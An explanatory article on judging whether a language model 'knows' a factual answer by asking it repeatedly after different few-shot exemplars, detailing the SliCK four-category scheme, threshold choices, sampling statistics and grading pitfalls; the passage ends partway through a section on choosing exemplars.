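# Using Consistent Answers Across Few-Shot Prompts to Test What a Language Model Knows, and Whether This Measures Self-Knowledge

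## What it means for a model to know an answer and to know that it knows

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it picks up facts, so it can answer many questions without looking anything up. It also gives false answers, often as fluently as true ones. To test which facts a model has learned, researchers commonly ask it the same question several times, each time after a different set of worked examples, and count how many answers match an answer key. They label the question "known" if the model gets it right often enough, and "unknown" otherwise.

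The value of such a label depends on what "know" means. A model may hold a fact in some form but fail to produce it on request. It may also produce the fact every time but be unable to tell that this answer is correct and the next one is made up. Researchers use "self-knowledge" to mean a model's ability to tell which questions it can answer and which it cannot. How to run the repetition test is much clearer than how well it measures that ability.

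### How a model produces an answer

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, one of Google's models, "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is the southernmost district of Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda.

They asked it as a closed-book question, meaning the model had no documents or search engine and had to rely on its weights, the numbers set during training. The term goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which argued that giving a model only the question shows how much knowledge it has stored. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a family of small models became much more accurate when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though the passage came from their training data. Training a model on a fact evidently doesn't guarantee that it can state the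 fact later.

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a decoder picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so one prompt gives one answer. Temperature sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and can give different answers to the same prompt. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A higher temperature makes the draw more varied.

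Suppose that each candidate answer were a single token, and that the model gave Belmopan a probability of 0.5, Punta Gorda 0.4 and some third town 0.1. Greedy decoding would return Belmopan every time. Sampling at T = 1 would return Belmopan 50% of the time and Punta Gorda 40%. At T = 0.5, Belmopan's share would rise to nearly 60% and Punta Gorda's would fall to about 38%. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to greedy decoding.

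Greedy decoding should in principle give the same output every time, but in practice it occasionally doesn't. A server usually processes several requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the arithmetic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt through the model Qwen3-8B in five such groupings. Four outputs matched, and the fifth differed from them starting at the 58th token. One prompt isn't enough to tell how common this is, though short factual answers often end well before the 58th token.

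The kind of model matters too. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow the question about Toledo District, given with no other text, with a second question, as in a quiz. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then often on people's preferences between responses. A chat model will normally treat the question as a request for an answer.

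Researchers get answers from a base model with a few-shot prompt, which shows the model a few solved examples, called exemplars, before the real question. If the real question asks for the capital of Toledo District, the exemplars might be questions about the capitals of four other places, each followed by its answer, so that the natural continuation after the last question is the name of a town. Gekhman and colleagues used four exemplars per prompt because four were enough to get answers in the right format.

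Exemplars can change the score a great deal, even when they don't supply the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports closed-book results with no exemplars, with one and with several. GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% on the trivia collection TriviaQA, and 14.4%, 25.3% and 41.5% on another question set, WebQuestions. The weights were the same throughout, so 14.4% would have been a poor estimate of what GPT-3 had stored for WebQuestions.

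### Why one answer is weak evidence

Under greedy decoding, PaLM 2-S answered "Belmopan" after some sets of examples and "Punta Gorda" after others. The wrong answer, Belmopan, is close, since it is the capital of Belize as a whole. A researcher who tried only one prompt would have concluded either that the model knew the answer or that it didn't, depending on which four examples came before the question. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that even changing only the separator between examples could shift accuracy by 30 percentage points.

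Rewording the question has a similar effect, though most of it doesn't show in average scores. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question under deterministic decoding. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% in their original wording and 38.4% when the majority verdict across all wordings decided, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The majority verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording for about 14% of the questions, and about 30% of the paraphrase sets contained at least two different verdicts.

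That 30% counts a set as mixed even when the model only wavers between a wrong answer and no answer, because the grading allowed three verdicts (correct, incorrect and not attempted). For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, 47% of the sets were mixed although it got only about 1% of the questions right, so most of that wavering can't have involved a right answer. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question, since human checkers judged between 92% and 98% of them to ask exactly the same thing as the original. Still, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) supports the general finding. The models it tested gave two or more different answers across paraphrases on 15% to 30% of benchmark questions, on average.

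Random sampling adds further variation. With the invented probabilities above, a single draw at T = 1 misses Punta Gorda 60% of the time, while ten draws all miss it only about 0.6% of the time. Greedy decoding removes this randomness, but Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that choosing the most likely token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the correct answer, taken as a whole, a higher probability.

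A correct answer can also mislead. Suppose a model answered every question about a district's capital with the largest town it associates with the district. It would be right about many districts without having stored any facts about capitals. Philosophers have long refused to count lucky guesses as knowledge, though their reasons differ. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) describe several in *Defining Knowledge*, including that a guess is not a belief and that the guesser has no justification. They also observe that much research on language models has used a far looser standard, crediting a model with knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly.

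Repetition deals with some of this, but only for the kinds of prompt that researchers repeat. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in 30 samples out of 30. When they added misleading material to the prompt, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. This is weak evidence that the model had never known the other two thirds of the answers, since people also give way to a confident crowd. It is safer to take "known" to mean known under certain prompts, and to describe those prompts when using the label.

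### Three questions inside "does the model know?"

In some of these failures the model seems to lack the fact, and in others it seems to have trouble retrieving it. Asking whether the model knows the capital of Toledo District combines three separate questions.

A model's weights can encode a fact even if an ordinary question doesn't bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a fact is encoded by giving the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and checking whether the model completes it correctly. A model might finish an encyclopedia's paragraph on Toledo District with "Punta Gorda" and still answer "Belmopan" to the bare question. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the weights or the model failed to recall it. It is also hard to prove that a fact is missing, because the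 survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as present in the weights if at least one possible wording would bring it out, and nobody can try every wording.

*Can the model reliably produce the answer?* This is a question about behaviour, and the known/unknown label addresses it. Studies set different standards for reliability. Calderon and colleagues require more than half of a model's gradable responses to be correct on each of four questions about a fact, two of them reversed (in this case, "Of which district is Punta Gorda the capital?"). Gekhman and colleagues, in the 2024 study, count a question as known to some degree if even one of many attempts succeeds. The same model can therefore "know" Toledo's capital by one paper's standard and not by another's, even when there is no disagreement about the facts.

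Self-knowledge concerns whether the model can tell that it can produce the answer. According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), it depends on a model's ability to recognise what it knows and what it doesn't. This is narrower than the philosophical sense of the word, which is an understanding of one's own experiences, beliefs and desires.

The last two questions differ because the researcher has an answer key and the model does not. Suppose one model answers "Punta Gorda" after ten different sets of exemplars, and another answers "Belmopan" after the same ten. If the correct answer is Punta Gorda, the researcher labels the question known for the first model and unknown for the second. Yet both models have the same output consistency, meaning how strongly the answers concentrate on one answer. A model that could inspect its own ten answers would find full agreement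 in either case, so it would need some other sign to tell whether its answer was correct.

In an early and influential use of the term, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured something different. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested self-knowledge by whether models expressed uncertainty about questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. For contrast, they included answerable questions, assuming that models would have the knowledge because Wikipedia covers it, but GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of those correctly. Recognizing that a question has no settled answer is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell which settled answers it knows. Toledo District has a definite capital, which a particular model may or may not be able to name.

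### The four cases

There are four cases, depending on whether a model can answer a question and whether it says it can. The examples below use the Toledo question, and "can answer" means that the model reliably gives Punta Gorda when the prompt calls for an answer.

| | The model says, or implies, that it can answer | The model says that it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| **It can answer** | It replies "Punta Gorda". | It replies "I don't know", although it names Punta Gorda whenever the prompt insists on an answer. |
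| **It cannot answer** | It replies "Belmopan" as if that were settled. | It replies "I don't know", and no prompt gets Punta Gorda out of it reliably. |

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this table to score chat models. The known/unknown label determines the row, and the model's reply determines the column. A model shows self-knowledge when its replies match the labels. A model that declined every question would never give a false answer, but it would show no self-knowledge because it would treat known and unknown questions the same way.

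Choosing the column is hard because chat models usually answer without first saying that they can. Cheng and colleagues count answering as a claim to know. They searched the replies of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, for phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure", found very few, and concluded that the model could be regarded as lacking the ability to recognise what it doesn't know. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model that had rarely seen refusals in training might answer everything even if its internal workings did distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

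### What researchers use the labels for

Many of the studies that need known/unknown labels are about false answers. Gekhman and colleagues studied how further training on new facts affects a model, so they first had to sort the training questions by how well the model already knew the answers. They built a four-grade scheme called SliCK to do this, and found that as the model learned the unknown items, it made more errors about things it had known before. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same scheme but keeps only the two extreme grades, to separate known facts clearly from new ones.

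These findings matter for choosing training data. In the 2024 experiments, removing the unknown items greatly reduced the harm from long training without lowering performance. A developer who wants to do the same needs labels made for their own model, because a question that is unknown to one model may be easy for another.

Researchers also use the labels to teach models to abstain, or decline to answer. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) did this in the prompt. They included exemplars that the model usually got wrong, with "I don't know" or a question mark as the answer, to encourage it to abstain on other questions it could not answer. Cheng and colleagues trained the model itself, pairing its unknown questions with a refusal and its known ones with a correct answer of its own. If a model abstains at the right times, a system could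 also use its abstentions to decide when to run a search or pass the question to another model. Abstaining correctly requires more of the model than labeling does. Researchers can look up which training questions were unknown, but the model has no label for a new question, so it will abstain in the right places only if something in its own processing separates the questions it can answer from the ones it can't.

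## How to label a question as known or unknown, step by step

To train a model on questions it can't answer, a developer first has to identify them. In November 2022, Li and colleagues did this by asking a model the same question in several few-shot settings. If the model answered correctly in "multiple" settings, they kept the correct answer. If it failed in most of them, they replaced the answer with "I don't know" for Google's T5 models, or with a question mark for its PaLM models.

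They needed only a few labels per model, because the labelled questions served as exemplars in a fixed prompt. The prompt for the smaller T5 model has nine questions. Six have ordinary answers, such as "the Atlantic Ocean" for a question about where the Hudson River ends. The other three, including one about a technical construction in algebra, are answered "I don't know". The larger T5 model's prompt has eight questions, one of which is answered "I don't know". The PaLM prompts begin with an instruction for the model to answer only the questions it knows.

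Li and colleagues used these prompts to collect each model's closed-book answers to many other questions. They wanted to build a model that relies on a supplied passage when the passage answers the question, and on its own memory when the passage is irrelevant. To train the second behavior, they paired questions with irrelevant passages and used the model's closed-book answers as the targets. When the model abstained, they recorded "unsure" as its answer.

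They don't report how many settings they tried, or any check that the labels were right. The rule is also ambiguous. If a model gets a question right in four settings out of ten, it has succeeded in multiple settings and failed in most, so the rule labels the question both known and unknown. This matters little to someone picking a few exemplars, who can choose clear cases, but labelling tens of thousands of questions requires a rule that gives each one exactly one label.

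### The SliCK procedure

Gekhman and colleagues published such a rule in May 2024 and named it SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. They assume that a model knows an answer if it produces that answer when asked. The reply can change with the exemplars, and also by chance under temperature sampling, so they measure how often the model produces the answer.

The method estimates P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M at temperature T answers question q with the correct answer a when the question follows a random set of exemplars. T = 0 means greedy decoding. Nobody can try every possible set of exemplars, so the estimate is the share of correct answers in a limited number of attempts.

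1. Collect questions that have one short correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues took theirs from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, a free database of facts. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation (Toledo District, capital, Punta Gorda), and each relation has its own question template. They dropped the questions with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the total.
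2. For each relation, draw ten random sets of four exemplars from a separate pool of questions. The exemplars use the same relation as the question, and the same ten sets serve every question in that relation.
3. Put the question after each of the ten sets and record the greedy answer. This gives ten answers.
4. With each of the ten prompts, sample 16 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, drawing each token from the 40 most probable ones. This gives another 160 answers, and 170 in all.
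5. Compare every answer with the answer key, and work out the share of correct answers separately for the greedy and the sampled ones.

Gekhman and colleagues' example prompt is about occupations. Every question starts with "Q:" and has the form "What kind of work does ... do?" The answer is on the next line, after "A:". The prompt uses these names and answers.

| Name in the question | Answer in the prompt |
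|---|---|
| Nicolas Roeg | film director |
| Crystal Geoffré | actor |
| Maurice Blondel | philosopher |
| Javier de Burgos | politician |
| Ron Konopka | left blank for the model to complete |

The correct answer for Ron Konopka is "geneticist". The exemplars don't contain it, but they show that the answer should be a job title of a word or two. Gekhman and colleagues found that the choice of exemplars affected the model's answer even when all of them came from one relation, so they used ten sets.

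They graded answers by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the key. Every accepted answer is therefore correct, but some rejected answers may be correct too. To see how often correct answers were rejected, they read 100 rejected answers, half from greedy decoding and half from sampling. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were more or less specific than the key.

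They considered this good enough, and it probably is for single answers, but a model tends to repeat itself. If the key is "film director" and the model writes "movie director" 170 times, exact match rejects all of them and the question looks completely unknown. The share of wrong labels could therefore differ from the share of wrongly rejected answers, and the 100 readings don't show by how much.

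### From 170 answers to one label

The two shares determine the category. In the formal definitions, T > 0 means any temperature above zero, although Gekhman and colleagues tried only 0.5.

| Category | Formal definition | In counts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct = 1 at T = 0 | All 10 greedy answers are right |
| MaybeKnown | P_Correct is between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | From 1 to 9 greedy answers are right |
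| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0 and is above 0 at T > 0 | No greedy answer is right, but at least 1 of the 160 sampled answers is |
| Unknown | P_Correct = 0 at T = 0 and at T > 0 | None of the 170 answers is right |

The first three categories together make up "Known". Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes produces the correct answer must have some association with the fact. Their examples, one for each category, show how broad "Known" is.

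| Question | Correct answer | Answers from the model | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes in every greedy answer | HighlyKnown |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Greedy answers include both Belmopan and Punta Gorda | MaybeKnown |
| What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Greedy answers include film director and actor; samples include musician and, at least once, journalist | WeaklyKnown |
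| Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Greedy answers include Louisiana and New Mexico; samples include Washington and Texas | Unknown |

Exact match against a strict key can also reject correct answers. In the last example, "Minnesota" would have been correct, though less precise, because Hubbard County is in Minnesota. Exact match would have rejected it along with "Louisiana" and "Texas".

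Suppose the question is who founded the fictional Larkmoor Observatory, and the correct answer is Edith Vane. The model names Vane in seven of its ten greedy answers and in 98 of its 160 sampled ones. The estimate of P_Correct is therefore 7/10 = 0.7 at T = 0 and 98/160, or about 0.61, at T = 0.5. Since 0.7 lies between 0 and 1, the question is MaybeKnown. The 0.61 doesn't affect the label, which would be the same for any number of correct greedy answers from one to nine.

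Suppose the question is where Edith Vane was born, and the key is Brackwell. None of the ten greedy answers is right, and three of the 160 samples are. The estimates are 0 for greedy answers and 3/160, or about 0.019, for samples, so the question is WeaklyKnown. If the only labels were known and unknown, both questions would count as known, although someone who asked the model once for Vane's birthplace would almost never get the right answer.

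An answer that greedy decoding never returns can still appear in the samples. Suppose, as a simplification, that each town is a single token and that after every prompt the model gives one wrong town a probability of 0.6, another wrong town 0.3 and Brackwell 0.1. Greedy decoding never returns Brackwell, but sampling at T = 0.5 returns it about 2.2% of the time. In 160 samples, Brackwell would appear three or four times on average. About 3% of the time it would not appear at all, and the question would be labelled Unknown.

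If any greedy answer is correct, the question's category depends only on the greedy answers, not on the sampled ones. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and one wrong answer 0.4 after each of the ten prompts, all ten greedy answers would be right and the question would be HighlyKnown, even though about 40% of the samples would give that wrong answer. HighlyKnown therefore means that the correct answer ranks first whichever exemplars the researcher uses, though the model may still give considerable probability to something else.

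### The result for PaLM 2-M, and what it cost

Gekhman and colleagues applied SliCK to PaLM 2-M, a base model from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Their training set had 81,700 questions from 12 relations. SliCK labeled 19,528 of the questions HighlyKnown, 20,674 MaybeKnown, 13,825 WeaklyKnown and 27,673 Unknown. The first row of the table below gives these counts as percentages, and the other rows give the percentages for three of the relations.

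| Questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 relations | 24% | 25% | 17% | 34% |
| What is the capital of a place? | 61% | 24% | 7% | 8% |
| Where was a person born? | 5% | 24% | 19% | 53% |
| What type of music does an artist play? | 3% | 45% | 25% | 26% |

In a footnote, Gekhman and colleagues give the overall shares as 24%, 23%, 17% and 36%. These match neither their training counts nor their test counts, but the difference is too small to affect their conclusions.

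The differences between relations are much larger. PaLM 2-M answered more than nine in ten of the capital questions correctly at least once, but fewer than half of the birthplace questions. The overall figure of 34% unknown therefore depends heavily on which relations a researcher includes, and is not very informative about the model without that list. Hardly any of the music questions were HighlyKnown, yet the model answered almost three quarters of them correctly at least once. One possible reason, which the counts alone can't confirm, is that an artist can fit several genre names but the answer key accepts only one. The model would then give the expected name after some prompts and not others.

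The number of questions labeled known also depends on the cutoff. Two thirds qualified when one correct answer out of 170 was enough, but only a quarter did when all ten greedy answers had to be correct.

The labelling took more than 15 million inference steps, where one step means generating one answer. At 170 answers per question, the 81,700 training questions account for about 13.9 million steps and the 10,481 test questions for another 1.8 million. Gekhman and colleagues say this amount of computation was the most important reason they studied only one model.

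A researcher could avoid much of that work by generating the greedy answers first and sampling only when all ten are wrong, because the 160 samples don't affect the label otherwise. With the counts above, 41,498 of the training questions would need sampling, and the total for the training set would fall from 13.9 million answers to about 7.5 million without changing any category. Someone who needs only the category, and not the value of P_Correct, could also stop sampling at the first correct answer. Even the full procedure takes only 170,000 short answers for a test of 1,000 questions.

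### Open models, chat models and reasoning models

Other groups have since run the procedure on models with public weights. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, from April 2026, applies it to two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and to Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 prompts with three exemplars each. For the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, 46.6% of 3,530 questions were HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown.

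These figures overstate how much the small model knew. They cover only four relations, which the researchers chose partly because more than 30% of the questions in each were HighlyKnown. The questions about capitals can be roughly compared with PaLM 2-M's. For Qwen 2.5-1.5B, 51% of them were HighlyKnown and 36% were in the bottom category, compared with 61% and 8% for PaLM 2-M. The test questions and prompts differed between the two models. Qwen 2.5-1.5B also had to answer a question correctly with 20 prompts instead of ten for it to count as HighlyKnown, which could explain part of the gap in that category.

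Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, also sorted EntityQuestions into the four categories for Qwen 2.5-1.5B. In another experiment, they used only five prompts of five exemplars each, which takes five answers per question instead of 170. They called a fact known if the model was right after at least one prompt, and unknown if it was wrong after all five. This method can't detect the weakest associations, such as the one with three correct samples in 160, but it does prevent a single unlucky set of exemplars from making a known fact look unknown.

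The procedure needs further changes for chat models, which add words around the answer and sometimes decline to give one. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, adapted it to Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the ten prompts with four exemplars each and put the instruction "Answer the following question" at the top. The exemplars came from the trivia collection TriviaQA and no longer shared a relation with the question. In their example, a question about which battle an Australian brigade fought in follows questions about a novelist, an airline, a dancer and a pop song. Such exemplars show the model that it should answer briefly, but give it less information about what kind of answer to give.

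They also replaced exact match with a looser test, which accepts a response if the correct answer or one of its listed aliases appears anywhere in it. This test correctly accepts "The capital is Punta Gorda", but it would also accept "It could be Belmopan or Punta Gorda", which is a reason to read some of the accepted answers too.

Pletenev and colleagues left out the WeaklyKnown category. Of their 21,036 questions, 14,373 (68%) were Unknown, 3,931 (19%) MaybeKnown and 2,732 (13%) HighlyKnown. To see which facts a model gains or loses when it learns new ones, they had to relabel the questions for every version they trained, which took about 210,000 answers each time.

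The original chat model refused to answer in 15% of cases, with phrases such as "I cannot verify the ...". A refusal never contains the correct answer, so this kind of grading counts it as a failure, though the model may be able to answer some of these questions. After Pletenev and colleagues trained the model on ten new facts, it stopped refusing, and 111 questions moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown. The original model had refused in 21% of those cases. The new answers could include lucky guesses, since the trained model also began repeating a few answers across many questions. It still helps to record refusals separately from wrong answers and to ask again for a best guess. If a chat service can search the web, that function must be off for the question to remain closed-book.

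A second language model can do the grading when the answers vary too much for string matching. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) includes a prompt that gives such a judge the question, the key and the model's answer, and asks whether the answer means the same thing as the key. The judge doesn't have to know the fact, because the prompt includes the key. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a similar judge with a separate verdict for refusals, and reports 98% agreement with a human annotator on questions with a single answer.

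That is accurate enough for measuring average performance, but SliCK is unusually sensitive to wrongly accepted answers, because one accepted answer in 170 takes a question out of the Unknown category. If a judge accepted 1% of wrong answers, independently each time, about 82% of the questions that the model never got right would leave that category. In practice, the share should be smaller, because the model repeats its wrong answers and a judge will usually treat the same answer the same way. Exact match avoids this error. If a judge is used, a person should check the accepted answers for any question that has only one or two of them.

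Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so it is important to grade the right part of the text. In *BARREL*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the sampling method to open reasoning models, including versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They sample several answers after each of several few-shot prompts and count a question as known if any answer is right. This removes the distinction between greedy and sampled answers, along with the grades of knowledge based on it.

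To test accuracy, Yang and colleagues had the models put the final answer in a box and graded it by string matching. They describe a common failure in which a model reaches the correct answer early in its reasoning and then switches to a wrong one. A grader that searched the whole text would mark that response as correct even though the user would receive a wrong answer, so labelling should also use only the final answer.

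All of these versions need short questions with an answer key, but most training data for chat models isn't in that form. Gekhman and colleagues left longer texts to future work. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* offers a partial solution, tested on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. The researchers had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, flag the examples that contained factual knowledge. They then wrote short questions in the style of EntityQuestions for those examples and ran SliCK on the questions. The labels apply to the facts in the questions, so a fact the larger model overlooked gets no label.

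## Choosing the prompts, the number of samples and the threshold

SliCK counts a question as known if at least one of 170 answers is right, whereas Cheng and colleagues require all ten answers to be right. The two rules can give the same question opposite labels, but each suits a different purpose. The prompts, the number of answers and the grading also affect the labels, and the best choice for one often depends on the others.

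### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a researcher asks a model four questions, using ten prompts for each, and gets 10, 7, 2 and 0 right answers. Three common rules label the questions as follows.

| Right answers out of ten | Right at least once | Right more than half the time | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Known | Known | Known |
| 7 | Known | Known | Unknown |
| 2 | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
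| 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The model "knows" 75%, 50% or 25% of the questions, depending on the rule.

Yang and colleagues label training questions for reasoning models "known" if the model gets them right at least once, and "unknown" if every attempt fails. The argument for this threshold is the same as for SliCK's broad "Known" group. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is stricter still, calling a question unknown only if all 256 sampled responses are wrong. The drawback is that "known" means very little, because one lucky guess is enough to qualify a question that the model nearly always gets wrong.

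Calderon and colleagues chose a majority threshold because above it the model is more likely to give a right answer than a wrong one. This is close to what a user who asks only once cares about.

Cheng and colleagues considered ten thresholds and chose "right every time" for simplicity. They call a high threshold conservative, because a model trained on such labels should answer only when it is very reliable. But with this threshold, the unknown group includes questions the model gets right nine times out of ten, and training teaches the model to decline those too.

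If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its n answers are independent, it meets the "at least once" threshold with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and the "every time" threshold with probability pⁿ. The table gives the chance that a question counts as known.

| True success rate | At least 1 of 160 | At least 1 of 10 | At least 6 of 10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
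| 10% | Nearly 100% | 65% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 70% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 85% | 3% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 90% |

A question that the model gets wrong 99% of the time will usually count as known under "at least once" with 160 samples, while a question it gets right 90% of the time will usually count as unknown under "all ten". As the number of answers grows, "at least once" becomes easier to pass and "every time" becomes harder, so a model that is right 99% of the time would pass "all 160" only about 20% of the time. With a majority rule, more answers only make the label more precise.

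A researcher can also use two cutoffs and discard the questions that fall between them. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. With ten answers per question, that would drop every question with four, five or six right answers. This separates the two groups clearly for training, but it makes the task look easier in any later test on those groups than it would be in practice, where users also ask borderline questions.

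Another option is to keep several grades. *When to Trust Context* (2025) takes 32 samples at a temperature of 0.5 and borrows SliCK's category names, but defines all four by the share of correct samples. A question is Highly Known with at least 28 correct answers, Maybe Known with 10 to 27, Weakly Known with 1 to 9, and Unknown with none. The shared names can mislead, because a question with about 40% of its samples wrong can be HighlyKnown in SliCK but would almost certainly be Maybe Known in this scheme.

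The threshold can even determine whether an intervention seems to help. Calderon and colleagues counted the questions with at least one right response out of eight, and those with all eight right. When Google's Gemma 3 models reasoned step by step before answering, the first number rose and the second fell. The paper's main conclusions held at five other thresholds, including 0.99, although the exact shares changed. Reporting results at two thresholds requires no new answers and would reveal cases like Gemma's.

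### More prompts or more samples?

A model can have a 10% success rate on two questions for different reasons. On one question, one set of exemplars in ten might always produce the right answer while the other nine never do. On the other, every set might produce it a tenth of the time. In both cases, 160 answers spread over ten prompts would include 16 right ones on average.

The two questions give different results when the researcher repeats a prompt. With 160 samples from a single prompt, the first question would get no right answers 90% of the time and 160 right answers the other 10%, while the second would get about 16. With 16 samples from each of ten randomly chosen prompts, the first question would still get no right answers about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰, the chance that none of the ten prompts works). The second would almost always get at least one.

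Samples from one prompt are therefore not independent evidence about the question. If K is the number of prompts and L the number of samples from each, the variance of the estimated success rate is

B/K + W/(KL),

where B is the variance in success rate between prompts and W is the average variance between samples from the same prompt. More samples per prompt reduce only the second term, but more prompts reduce both. For the first question B is 0.09 and W is zero, so ten prompts give a standard error of 9.5 percentage points whether the researcher takes one sample from each or 16. For the second question the values are reversed, and 160 samples bring the error down to 2.4 points.

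The 80% in the threshold table also assumes that the answers are independent. If the model's 1% success rate comes from one prompt in a hundred that always works, a researcher who tries ten prompts has only about a 10% chance of including that one, however many samples they take from each. For a fixed number of answers, taking one sample from each of many prompts is therefore better than repeatedly sampling a few.

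Gekhman and colleagues have some direct evidence for using several prompts. They trained their model further on questions that didn't contain the test answers, then checked how often it got the test questions labeled Unknown right. It should still have failed on questions it truly didn't know. When the labels came from fewer than ten exemplar sets, the model got more of the "unknown" questions right, so those labels were less reliable. Using fewer sets presumably also meant taking fewer samples, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the number of prompts from that of the number of samples. It also doesn't show that ten sets are enough, since they didn't try more.

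The total number of answers limits what a researcher can conclude from a run of failures. If the answers are independent, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 160 failures the limit is about 1.9%, and for 256 it is 1.2%. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero in n samples. The researchers drew at least 16,384 samples per mathematics problem and continued until they had ten successes or 32,768 samples. Labelling facts rarely requires that many samples, because a model that names the right town once in 10,000 attempts may be guessing.

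Far fewer answers are enough to estimate an overall share. Calderon and colleagues chose eight responses per question because resampling showed that the share of facts above their threshold was then stable to within half a percentage point. Individual labels are much less stable. A question with a true success rate of 60% would get more than four right answers out of eight only 59% of the time, so its label would be nearly random. These errors partly cancel out in the overall share.

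Sampling settings also affect which answers can appear. *TruthRL* sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a "top-p" of 0.9, which limits each draw to the fewest top-ranked tokens that cover 90% of the probability. In the earlier Brackwell example, two wrong towns had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the right one had 0.1. At this temperature the two wrong towns cover about 96%, so the right one can't appear even in 256 samples. With SliCK's settings, it usually would.

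A higher temperature brings out weaker associations, but it makes a threshold of "correct every time" much harder to meet. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and one wrong answer 0.2 at T = 1, all ten of its samples will be correct about 11% of the time at that temperature, compared with 55% at T = 0.5.

### Which exemplars to show

Gekhman and colleagues took their exemplars from the same relation as the question because earlier work had favored exemplars that resemble the question. Such exemplars also show the model how precise its answer should be. A model that sees four exemplars with counties as answers is more likely to answer "Hubbard County" than "Minnesota" when asked where Benedict is. Mixed exemplars, like those that Pletenev and colleagues took from TriviaQA, are easier to prepare because the same sets work for every question. But a wrong answer may then only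 mean that the model misjudged what kind of answer was expected. Same-relation exemplars, however, make it easier to guess correctly because they narrow the range of plausible answers.

Whether the model already knows the answers to the exemplars may also matter. *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge* (Lee, Atreya and colleagues, 2023) compared sets of five exemplars on three collections of questions that each have several right answers. On its own, the model could give none of the exemplars' answers in the "unknown" sets, about half in the "half-known" sets, and all or nearly all in the "known" sets. The exemplars always showed correct answers. The table gives the scores on two of the collections for Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

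| Question set | Unknown exemplars | Random | Half-known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| QAMPARI | 10.9 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |

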